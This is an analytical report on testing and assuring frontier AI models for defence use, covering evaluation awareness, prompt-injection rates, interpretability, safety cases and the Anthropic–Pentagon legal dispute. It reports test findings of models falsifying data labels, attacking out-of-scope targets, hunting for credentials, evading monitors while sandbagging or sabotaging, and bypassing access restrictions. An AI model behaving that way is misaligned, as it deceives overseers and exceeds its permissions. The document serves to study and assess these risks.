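If a model completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing accuracy above 99% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the model fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials.

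Engineers grade protective equipment, such as emergency shut-off valves, by how rarely it fails when needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces the usual scale of safety integrity levels. The last column below applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range.

| Safety integrity level | Tolerable chance of failure on demand | Clean trials needed |
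|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

If an officer needs ten minutes to check each of the model's answers, checking 30,000 trials takes 5,000 hours. About 30 officers would have to work full time to finish within the 30 days that the Department of War allows for fielding a new model. Software can check map references far faster, but it can't check whether an intelligence summary is complete.

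Testers can also overcount their trials. A tester who writes 300 situations and rewords each one 100 times has 30,000 prompts. But if the model's mistakes depend on the situation, not the wording, all 100 versions pass or fail together. The test then counts as only 300 trials and supports a failure rate below 1%, not the 0.01% the tester claims.

### Attackers, new conditions and new versions

The rule of three assumes that the cases in service come from the same source as the test cases. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the cases. Suppose one input in 100,000 makes a model fail. A test on 30,000 random inputs would miss all such inputs about 74% of the time, and the tester would then correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. An attacker who finds one of those inputs can send it repeatedly, and the model may fail every time.

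Two sets of attacks can also produce quite different success rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect prompt injections in tests with the company's own automated attacker. If every attack had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests, the estimated chance of a success within 15 attempts was 8.5%. That is much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0%, but an operator who relied on the first test would have expected only about a third of the risk found in the second.

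Conditions can change even when no one is attacking the system, and its failure rate can change with them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, its failure rate under those instructions was below 0.015%. In 10,000 runs of the basic version, it falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is more than ten times that limit.

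The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an even larger effect when it simulated a cybersecurity test in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The model's failure rate depends on the instructions, so an operator who writes vague ones should expect a rate closer to the higher figure.

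A new version of a model may need to go through all its trials again, because its weights are different. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Astra, using software to imitate the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, but it was flagged more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. An agency that had approved Sol for a network full of stored passwords and then switched to Astra would have had a model that was better on average but possibly worse for that network.

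### Tests that a model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Testers usually measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. How often a model mentions being tested appears to depend on both the test and the model. In Apollo's scenarios, Astra mentioned that it might be under test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% at its maximum setting. On the replayed coding tasks, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, compared with 0.76% for the models that first did those tasks as real work. CNAS reports a rate above 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests of misaligned behaviour, up from below 10% for its predecessor.

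A model that always obeys its operator and one that obeys only when it believes someone is testing it will both pass every test they recognise, so passing those tests can't show an agency which one it is buying. Only trials that the model mistook for real work count as evidence. If a model completes 20,000 trials without a failure but recognised half of them as tests, only 10,000 count, and the upper limit on its failure rate doubles from 0.015% to 0.03%.

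That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the model is equally likely to recognise any trial as a test. A model is more likely to recognise a contrived scenario than an ordinary one, and testers contrive scenarios to tempt it into misbehaving, so it might recognise nearly all the trials that matter. Apollo, which had only three days with Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

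OpenAI tried to correct for the problem on its coding tasks by dropping every case in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra didn't improve only by getting better at spotting tests, although the filter can't catch suspicions that neither model wrote down. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

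Failures are also harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that no real system was at risk, the test overstates the danger. AISI is running further experiments on this. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their limits. A model that goes beyond its limits in simulations is therefore still a concern if it sometimes mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

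In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum for Apollo, Pistillo and Stix (2025) conclude that tests can reveal that a model is unreliable. They know of no test that can guarantee a model is reliable. They compare testing to a background check, which looks for reasons to turn a candidate down. They would test for behaviours such as disabling oversight, copying the model's own weights elsewhere, underperforming on purpose and lying about completed work.

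### Written reasoning that reveals less

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can catch some behaviour that doesn't show in its answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) disclosed that this had become harder with Astra. Compared with Sol, the new model had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When told to underperform on a test without getting caught, it escaped detection. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage tasks.

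The system card adds that telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to write much less reasoning, which was occasionally enough to evade a monitor that checked only its reasoning. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. AISI's results suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI's production monitor reads actions and results as well as reasoning, but according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, the card reports significantly lower monitorability for this kind of monitor too, across most output lengths. OpenAI thinks something as blatant as a mass deletion should still be detectable from actions alone. Actions are much less help when a model does poor work on purpose, such as leaving a ship out of an intelligence summary, because this can look like an honest mistake.

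This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke fewer restrictions overall than Sol did. The finding is therefore mainly a warning about the measurement method. But the figures for evaluation awareness come from the same method, so a future model that wrote less could appear less aware of tests even if it were just as aware.

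Fortune (2026) links the concern to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes text through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune that they feared Astra itself less than the possibility that other companies may take the technique further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and it is still looking for the cause.

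### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research tries to examine a model's internal calculations rather than its written reasoning. Most of its findings are correlations, for example that a certain pattern of numbers appears whenever a model reads about weapons. But an official deciding whether to approve a system needs to know what causes its decisions. To test whether a pattern is a cause, researchers change it and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

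In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku identified the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin, but it might have either memorised a link between the two cities or worked out the state first. The researchers found internal features that seemed to represent Texas, suppressed them, and inserted the features for California taken from another prompt. They left the original prompt unchanged, and the model answered Sacramento. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer, so the experiment supports the claim that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

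The result is convincing, but the question was very easy. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing even a short prompt took hours, so nobody could check 30,000 trials this way.

Anthropic's experiment inhibiting Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness comes closer to what an official needs. Testers could run a set of tests twice, once normally and once with awareness suppressed, and treat any rise in misbehaviour as a measure of how much the first run understated it. They would also need to repeat the tests with random disturbances of equal strength, because any large disturbance might make the model behave worse. If misbehaviour didn't rise, that might be because they had suppressed only some of the features involved.

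Official research plans treat most of the problem as unsolved. DARPA describes causal interpretability as a set of academic proofs of concept. It wants methods that can predict how a model's internals will behave under stress and trace an agent's failure to a cause many steps earlier. It also warns that software which explains models automatically may produce fluent but false accounts, leading people to trust a model more than they should.

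Showing that a model has no secret loyalty is harder still, because an auditor would have to account for everything that influences its behaviour, whereas the Texas experiment had to identify only one step. Help Net Security contrasts this with inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. A model's weights contain no comparable signal, and interpretability researchers have not yet produced findings that the whole field accepts.

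### Formal guarantees

A mathematical proof can cover cases that no tester tried, because it doesn't depend on sampling. Certified robustness provides such proofs for small changes to a picture. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, opened its more ambitious Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million.

In this approach, engineers write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and specify which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI's proposed actions keep the probability of an unacceptable outcome below a stated limit. The approach extends the reasoning behind the water tank's backup controller to systems with many more variables.

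The method might suit grid balancing, because equations describe how power flows and engineers agree on what counts as an overload. Like the tank's guarantee, the proof would hold only as long as its assumptions did. For intelligence work, nobody knows how to write the specification. The programme funds research, and nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a frontier model doing open-ended work.

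### From the laboratory to the field

Military testers divide their work into two stages. Developmental testing is mainly meant to find faults, and it takes place in controlled conditions while engineers can still change the system. Operational testing puts the system in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. This second stage matters more for AI models than for most equipment because the models' failure rates depend so much on their instructions and surroundings. DARPA says today's fixed benchmarks don't credibly predict an agent's performance in the field, and it wants tests that disrupt the environment while the agent is working.

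Pistillo and Stix recommend beginning operational tests with unclassified information, few permissions and tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as automating documents. If a monitor flags a suspicious output, testers should stop, save the model's context window at that moment and return it to the laboratory, where they can rerun the situation thousands of times to see what the model might have done next. Because the situation came from real work, the model is less likely to recognize the reruns as a test.

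They also want each agency to write down acceptable failure rates before testing starts, so nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results. They concede that the science can't yet supply a precise threshold, and suggest that for some uses, such as warfighting, the acceptable rate could be 0%. An agency could apply that limit by rejecting any model that fails once, but testing can't show that a model meets it, since even a million trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 3 in a million.

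CNAS also warns that if agencies reject models for bad intentions in their written reasoning, developers will have a reason to train models to hide those intentions.

### An assurance case for one narrow use

No single test can show that a system is fit to deploy, so engineers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the safety case, a type of assurance case focused on safety that safety-critical industries used long before AI companies adopted the term.

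Suppose a grid company receives 20,000 maintenance reports a year, about 200 of which describe dangerous damage. It wants a model to mark each report as urgent or routine, and engineers will read only the urgent ones. The company decides that the sorting may leave a dangerously damaged line in full use at most once in five years. Its argument could run as follows:

1. The model marks fewer than 1% of dangerous reports as routine. The evidence is a test on 300 past reports of damage, in which it missed none.
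2. It will therefore miss at most about two dangerous reports a year.
3. Sensors and scheduled inspections find nine out of ten damaged lines before they fail, according to the company's records. That leaves 0.2 a year, or one in five years.
4. The model can do nothing except mark reports, because ordinary software gives it no other permission.
5. The approval covers one version of the model, and the company will repeat the tests before it installs another.

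The company's arithmetic is right, but it multiplied the two rates as if they were independent, and an attacker can make both checks fail together. The 1% in the first step doesn't apply to the bribed contractor's false reports. He would also choose damage that no sensor covers, such as a cracked support, so the third step would fail too.

Writers of safety cases call such a counter-argument a defeater. The company could answer it by changing the procedure, but not by testing the model on 3,000 old reports instead of 300. It could let the model move reports up the queue but never remove them, have an engineer read every report within a week, and accept a repair as finished only when a second crew has confirmed it. At three minutes a report, the reading would take 1,000 hours a year, about half of one person's job. The model would save less labour than the company had hoped, but a deceived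 model could then only delay the discovery of damage.

OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026, the same month it published Astra's system card. The card contains much of the evidence a safety case would need, including results that count against the model. It can't contain all of it, because a safety case has to specify a particular use and a tolerable risk, and a developer doesn't know the layout of a customer's control room.

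Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object that AI companies have already weakened the idea of a safety case. A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a threshold that someone else has set, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the threshold. They also criticise claims such as a model "not causing large-scale catastrophe", which give no number and define no terms. This objection is sound, because without the grid company's limit of one line in five years, nobody could tell whether 300 clean trials were enough.

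### How much evidence is enough

Khlaaf and Myers West want AI in defence to meet the same risk thresholds as other dangerous systems. Their best argument is that if the United States could keep such limits through the Cold War, competition with China is a poor reason to drop them. Chauncey Starr, a former Manhattan Project engineer, developed the first formal risk analysis for nuclear technology during an arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed that nuclear power should carry no more risk than people accept in everyday life, about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Khlaaf and Myers West add that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much risk is tolerable, and engineers should only measure it, because a company that does both has an interest in the result.

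A threshold requires failures that people can count. It is clear whether a valve has closed, but two experienced analysts may disagree about whether a summary is misleading. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is reasonable for a reactor's safety system but harder to defend for work that people already do. If tired engineers miss 3% of damage reports, rejecting a model that misses 1% would make the grid more dangerous. Khlaaf and Myers West's position is strongest when failure can't be defined for a particular use, because then nobody can show that the model is safe enough for it.

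Others would approve models one use at a time. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* argues against any general stamp of "safe for government". The opinion article, by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, proposes that testers score a model statistically under the conditions of one mission and accredit it for that mission alone. General models might coordinate the work, while narrower tools that had passed their own tests carried it out. This matches what tests can establish, and Khlaaf and Myers West agree that evidence has to be specific to a use. They compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

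The amount of testing needed for use-by-use approval grows quickly, though. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of 50 uses takes 150,000 trials without a failure, and repeating them for a new version every month would take 1.8 million a year. People also tend to use an approved tool for related jobs that nobody tested. The article proposes Directive 3000.09 as the standard, but the directive doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or clearly cover software that only advises. Somebody would therefore still need to set the thresholds.

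The dominant view in the Pentagon is that delay is the greater risk. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The best evidence for this view is a comparison of two models. When a simulated workplace denied access to something, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in only 19%, so holding Astra back for six months of testing would have meant using Sol for six more months.

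Critics reply that speed has become the goal. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department's strategy measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact", but none of the measures it names is a failure rate. An agency would need tests to discover that the switch from Sol to Astra brought weaker monitoring along with better behaviour. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the White House's June directives on AI security as a turn towards caution, although faster adoption is still a stated aim of both directives.

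A simple comparison shows where the two sides differ. Let B be the benefit lost in each month of delay, t the number of months that testing takes, q the chance that testing finds a serious fault that engineers can then fix, and H the harm that this fault would otherwise do. Waiting is worthwhile when

q × H > t × B

Suppose testing takes three months and each month of delay does 1 unit of harm. If a fault would do 10 units of harm, as it might in office work, waiting makes sense only when q is above 30%. If a fault would do 1,000 units, as it might in targeting, waiting makes sense whenever q is above 0.3%. The department's strategy gives the same answer for office work and targeting.

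If models can tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), q falls and there is less reason to wait for test results. That seems to favour the Pentagon's view, but it also means that more faults reach the field, where the only remaining protection is to keep H small. For example, a new model could go to GenAI.mil within 30 days to fill in travel forms, while Maven kept the version that had already passed its tests.

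## Whether the supplier or the state holds control

The Pentagon can keep a tested version of a model in Maven only while it has the right and the means to run it, and both depend partly on the company that trained the model. Even if the developer can easily control a model, the government that relies on it may be unable to change its refusals or keep an old version running. In 2026 this problem led to two lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which produced unusually detailed public evidence about who can do what to a deployed model.

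### Weights, updates, refusals and logs

Much of that evidence is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. The order sets out undisputed facts about Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security users. The table compares Claude Gov with the usual arrangements for a commercial service and for an open-weight model.

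| Point of control | Commercial service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | Open-weight model run by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the weights | Developer or its cloud partner | The department, a contractor or their cloud provider | Operator |
| Who can change the model | Developer, at any time | Anthropic trains a new version, and the department decides whether to install it | Operator |
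| Who can switch it off | Developer | The department's side only | Operator |
| What makes it refuse | Training, plus live filters | Training; the monitor can't intervene | Training, which the operator can alter |
| Who sees prompts and logs | Usually the developer | The department's side only | Operator |

Whoever runs a model's weights can keep it working after a dispute with its developer. Once Anthropic has delivered Claude Gov, it can't access the model, alter it or shut it down. It also can't patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it. Anthropic's power over the department therefore lies mainly in deciding whether to supply a new version and what to put into it.

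Limits on use can come from the contract as well as from the model. Anthropic's usage policy is a contractual promise, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it or seeing whether the department keeps it. A refusal trained into the weights applies even to uses the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had some prompts refused because it was using the commercial model. Anthropic and its partners then arranged suitable access.

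On a disconnected network, the supplier can't switch the model off remotely or see its logs. The state also loses some of the supplier's help, which can no longer include spotting misuse or running live filters, and someone has to physically carry in any urgent correction. The model's trained refusals remain because they are part of the weights.

IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* relays a WIRED allegation that a contractor's personal Claude agent ran on a Pentagon system for about two months and apparently sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. The system was on NIPRNet, an unclassified network that the Pentagon connects to the internet, unlike its isolated classified networks, SIPRNet and JWICS. Accenture, the contractor's employer, says an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations. If they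 are true, the Pentagon had lost control of which models were on its network, and that control matters as much as the terms it negotiates with suppliers.

### How the dispute unfolded

The department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It didn't treat those terms as a security risk at the time, and that July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In the autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, it asked for the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

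On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. In February, The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* relayed a Reuters report that the department was pressing OpenAI, Google and xAI for similar freedom. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

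Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation the same day. The attack on Iran began a day later, while Claude was still in Maven. In late March The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the military was still using Claude in the bombing campaign.

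Anthropic received its formal notice on 4 March, but the talks continued. That same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about draft contract wording, writing "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

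Meanwhile the department moved its classified work to other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90% had moved, including all the work on Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 20 November CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply chain work and anything Anthropic refuses to allow. His answer leaves room for other uses and doesn't quite confirm that the move is complete.

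### What each side wanted

The Pentagon argued mainly about who decides. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander could work that way during a missile attack. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies.

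"Lawful" covers more than Parnell's assurance suggests. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so the clause would have allowed a use that he said the department didn't want. Michael described Anthropic's limits in November as covering battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two in the court record, though he may have been describing terms that Anthropic gave up during the talks.

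In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he wrote that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This objection would weaken as models improved. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. He also offered to work with the department on reliability, but says it didn't accept.

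His objection to domestic surveillance would get stronger with a more reliable model, because it would be better at piecing together personal records. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, on a scale the law didn't anticipate.

The reliability claim is consistent with research on escalation, prompt injection and testing. But Amodei's statement, like the department's strategy, doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, so the department couldn't tell what test result would persuade Anthropic to lift the limit.

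OpenAI's terms make the Pentagon's position harder to understand. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles OpenAI published on 8 July. According to them, the company's contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. That is one more limit than Anthropic insisted on, yet the Pentagon put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil the following month.

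The difference may be who interprets the limits, which the quoted terms don't specify. A ban on "directing" a weapon might still let a model choose targets for another program to attack. A supplier that lets the government decide what counts as directing has given up much of its control, even if the ban stays in the contract.

### Two courts on the same facts

Judge Lin ruled largely for Anthropic in August. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the government produced no evidence that the company could do so. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government had designated Anthropic to punish the company for its public criticism.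 Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she also found the risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the person needn't have a bad motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority instead relied on training, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

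Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion or deception, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings are consistent on the technology. Lin was concerned with the copy already running, which Anthropic can't change, and the majority with the next version, which Anthropic would make. The majority had some reason for concern, because a supplier that openly opposes a use may well train its next model to refuse it. But every developer could do the same, including the ones that replaced Anthropic. The department also tests each version before approving it, so it would probably notice an open refusal. Anthropic's refusal to sign was a good reason to buy from someone else, but it is weak evidence that another company's model is safer to depend on.

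ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the appeals ruling bars Claude from Defense Department work, but not from the whole government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor.

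The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court had not yet decided.

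### State-owned controls and replaceable models

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the state own everything around the model and treat the model as a replaceable part. Suppliers' models would only provide analysis. State-owned software would choose which model gets each task, apply the limits, keep the logs and block any consequential action until an authorised person approves it.

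Suppose a headquarters wants a list of bridges that could carry an enemy column. The software sends the question to supplier A's model and, if that model refuses or fails, to supplier B's. The answer arrives in a common format, with each bridge's location, load limit and source, plus a confidence score. A rule rejects any bridge without a source, an officer approves the rest, and the log records which model and version produced the list.

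Wei and Shu describe five ways a supplier can shape military decisions, and the design would help with most of them. A second supplier weakens the threat to withdraw a model. Keeping a tested copy of the model protects the state from unwanted updates, provided the licence allows the state to keep one. Staff who work with several models are less likely to adapt their habits to one company's rules. State-owned logs would record a model's inputs and outputs, though not why it answered as it did.

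Having a second supplier only partly protects against the fifth way, in which the supplier builds limits into the model. If supplier A's model openly refuses a request, the software can easily send it to supplier B. But if the model finds ten bridges and lists only nine, the software has no reason to ask supplier B. Asking both models every time would double the cost and still miss any bridge that both leave out. Replacing a supplier also doesn't help when the alternatives have the same limits. For example, a department that wanted a model to direct autonomous weapons would find that both OpenAI and Anthropic ban this use.

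State ownership also has a drawback, because the state would write its own limits. That is appropriate for most military work. It is least reassuring for domestic surveillance, where Amodei's complaint was that existing law permits too much.

Wei and Shu offer no experiment, and they withhold their internal methods as trade secrets. The Pentagon's migration comes closest to testing whether a model can be replaced. The Pentagon took about six months to move 90% of the classified work off the old model, which was still running and whose maker had offered to help. Replacement is therefore possible, but six months would be far too slow if a model became unusable during a war. Michael himself called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute.

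### What a replacement has to pass

A common format makes models easy to swap, but the same confidence score can mean different things in different models. Suppose the software accepts any answer with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 and sends the rest to an officer. If 95% of the accepted answers from supplier A's model are right, but only 80% of those from supplier B's, switching from A to B would quadruple the error rate among accepted answers. Engineers would have to measure the calibration of supplier B's model and set a new threshold.

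They would also have to adapt the standing instructions, repeat any fine-tuning and design new prompt injections, because attacks built for the old model may not expose the new one's weaknesses. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version of Claude with prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with model baselines and human responses. A different company's model needs at least as much testing, because less of the evidence from earlier tests applies to it.

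Running both models on the same past cases reduces the number of answers officers have to check. Suppose the models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 80. Officers need to check only those 80 to find out which model is more accurate. If the new model is right on 50 and the old one on 30, the new one is probably better, because equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

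But the new model also made 30 mistakes that the old one didn't. Officers who have spent a year learning the old model's weak spots won't be looking for these new mistakes. The comparison also misses every question that both models got wrong, so testers still need some cases with independently checked answers.

Michael's public evidence for the switch is that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. These opinions are useful, but they don't measure how often each model fails, and Michael was defending his own policy.

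A spare model is useful in an emergency only if it has already passed its tests. Keeping a second model ready doubles the number of trials an agency has to run, and the agency has to retest either model whenever it is updated. An agency could reasonably pay for a tested spare for targeting but not for processing travel forms.

### Why removing refusals doesn't ensure obedience

GenAI.mil now offers military-tuned models, which are commercial models that suppliers have adapted for government users. Tuning can remove refusals that make little sense in military work, but a model that refuses less doesn't necessarily follow orders better.

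Suppose a model receives 1,000 lawful orders, refuses 20, misunderstands 15 and carries out 965 correctly. Its supplier then trains it never to refuse. If those 20 orders were difficult and the model gets half of them wrong, it now carries out 975 correctly and gets 25 wrong. It has become more useful, but the hidden failures have risen from 15 to 25. These are harder to deal with than refusals, because an officer notices a refusal at once and can give the job to someone else, while a misunderstood order may come to light only after the model has acted.

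The California court order notes, as an undisputed fact, that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Models can depart from those goals without refusing anything. The models that launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands did more than they were told, and training them to refuse less wouldn't have made them wait for permission.

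Refusals can also protect the operator. An intruder with a stolen account can give orders that look official, and a model trained to accept every order will follow them. Ordinary software can check an officer's identity and permissions more reliably than a model, which is a good argument for the state-owned authorisation that Wei and Shu propose.

The Pentagon's own systems may limit its users more than suppliers' refusals do. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of agents, programming access and a connection to email. A contract allowing every lawful use wouldn't provide any of these features, and adding them would give a hijacked model more ways to do harm.

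## What companies, universities and government programmes cover and miss

No one has found a dependable way to stop hidden instructions from hijacking AI models, which makes it riskier to connect GenAI.mil's models to email. The US government wants universities to work on this and similar problems through AI Forge, a research programme announced on 1 June 2026 by DARPA, CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities. Companies already work hard on most of these problems. DARPA justifies the programme by saying that companies neglect them because solving them brings no quick profit, but that is true of only a few.

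### How AI Forge works

In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The programme guide that DARPA published in June draws on that workshop and lists fifteen challenges, five in each of three areas:

- Interpretability covers finding the causes of a model's behaviour, tracing late failures to early mistakes, automating explanations, auditing agents' plans and checking scientific results that exceed human expertise.
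- Control covers models that defer when unsure, records of where each component came from, sandboxes (enclosures that limit what an agent can reach), correcting agents while they work and tests that predict performance in the field.
- Robustness to attack covers poisoned training data, attackers who adapt, groups of agents that an enemy has partly taken over, systems that keep learning and measurements that certification officials can trust.

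*Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), written by the manager of AI Forge, describes companies as having great computing power but a narrow focus, and universities as having a broad focus but little computing power. DARPA wants the two to work together, and argued in its June announcement that research needing both scale and knowledge of the mission is hard to do in either place. AI Forge therefore offers university teams computing power and credits for using frontier models.

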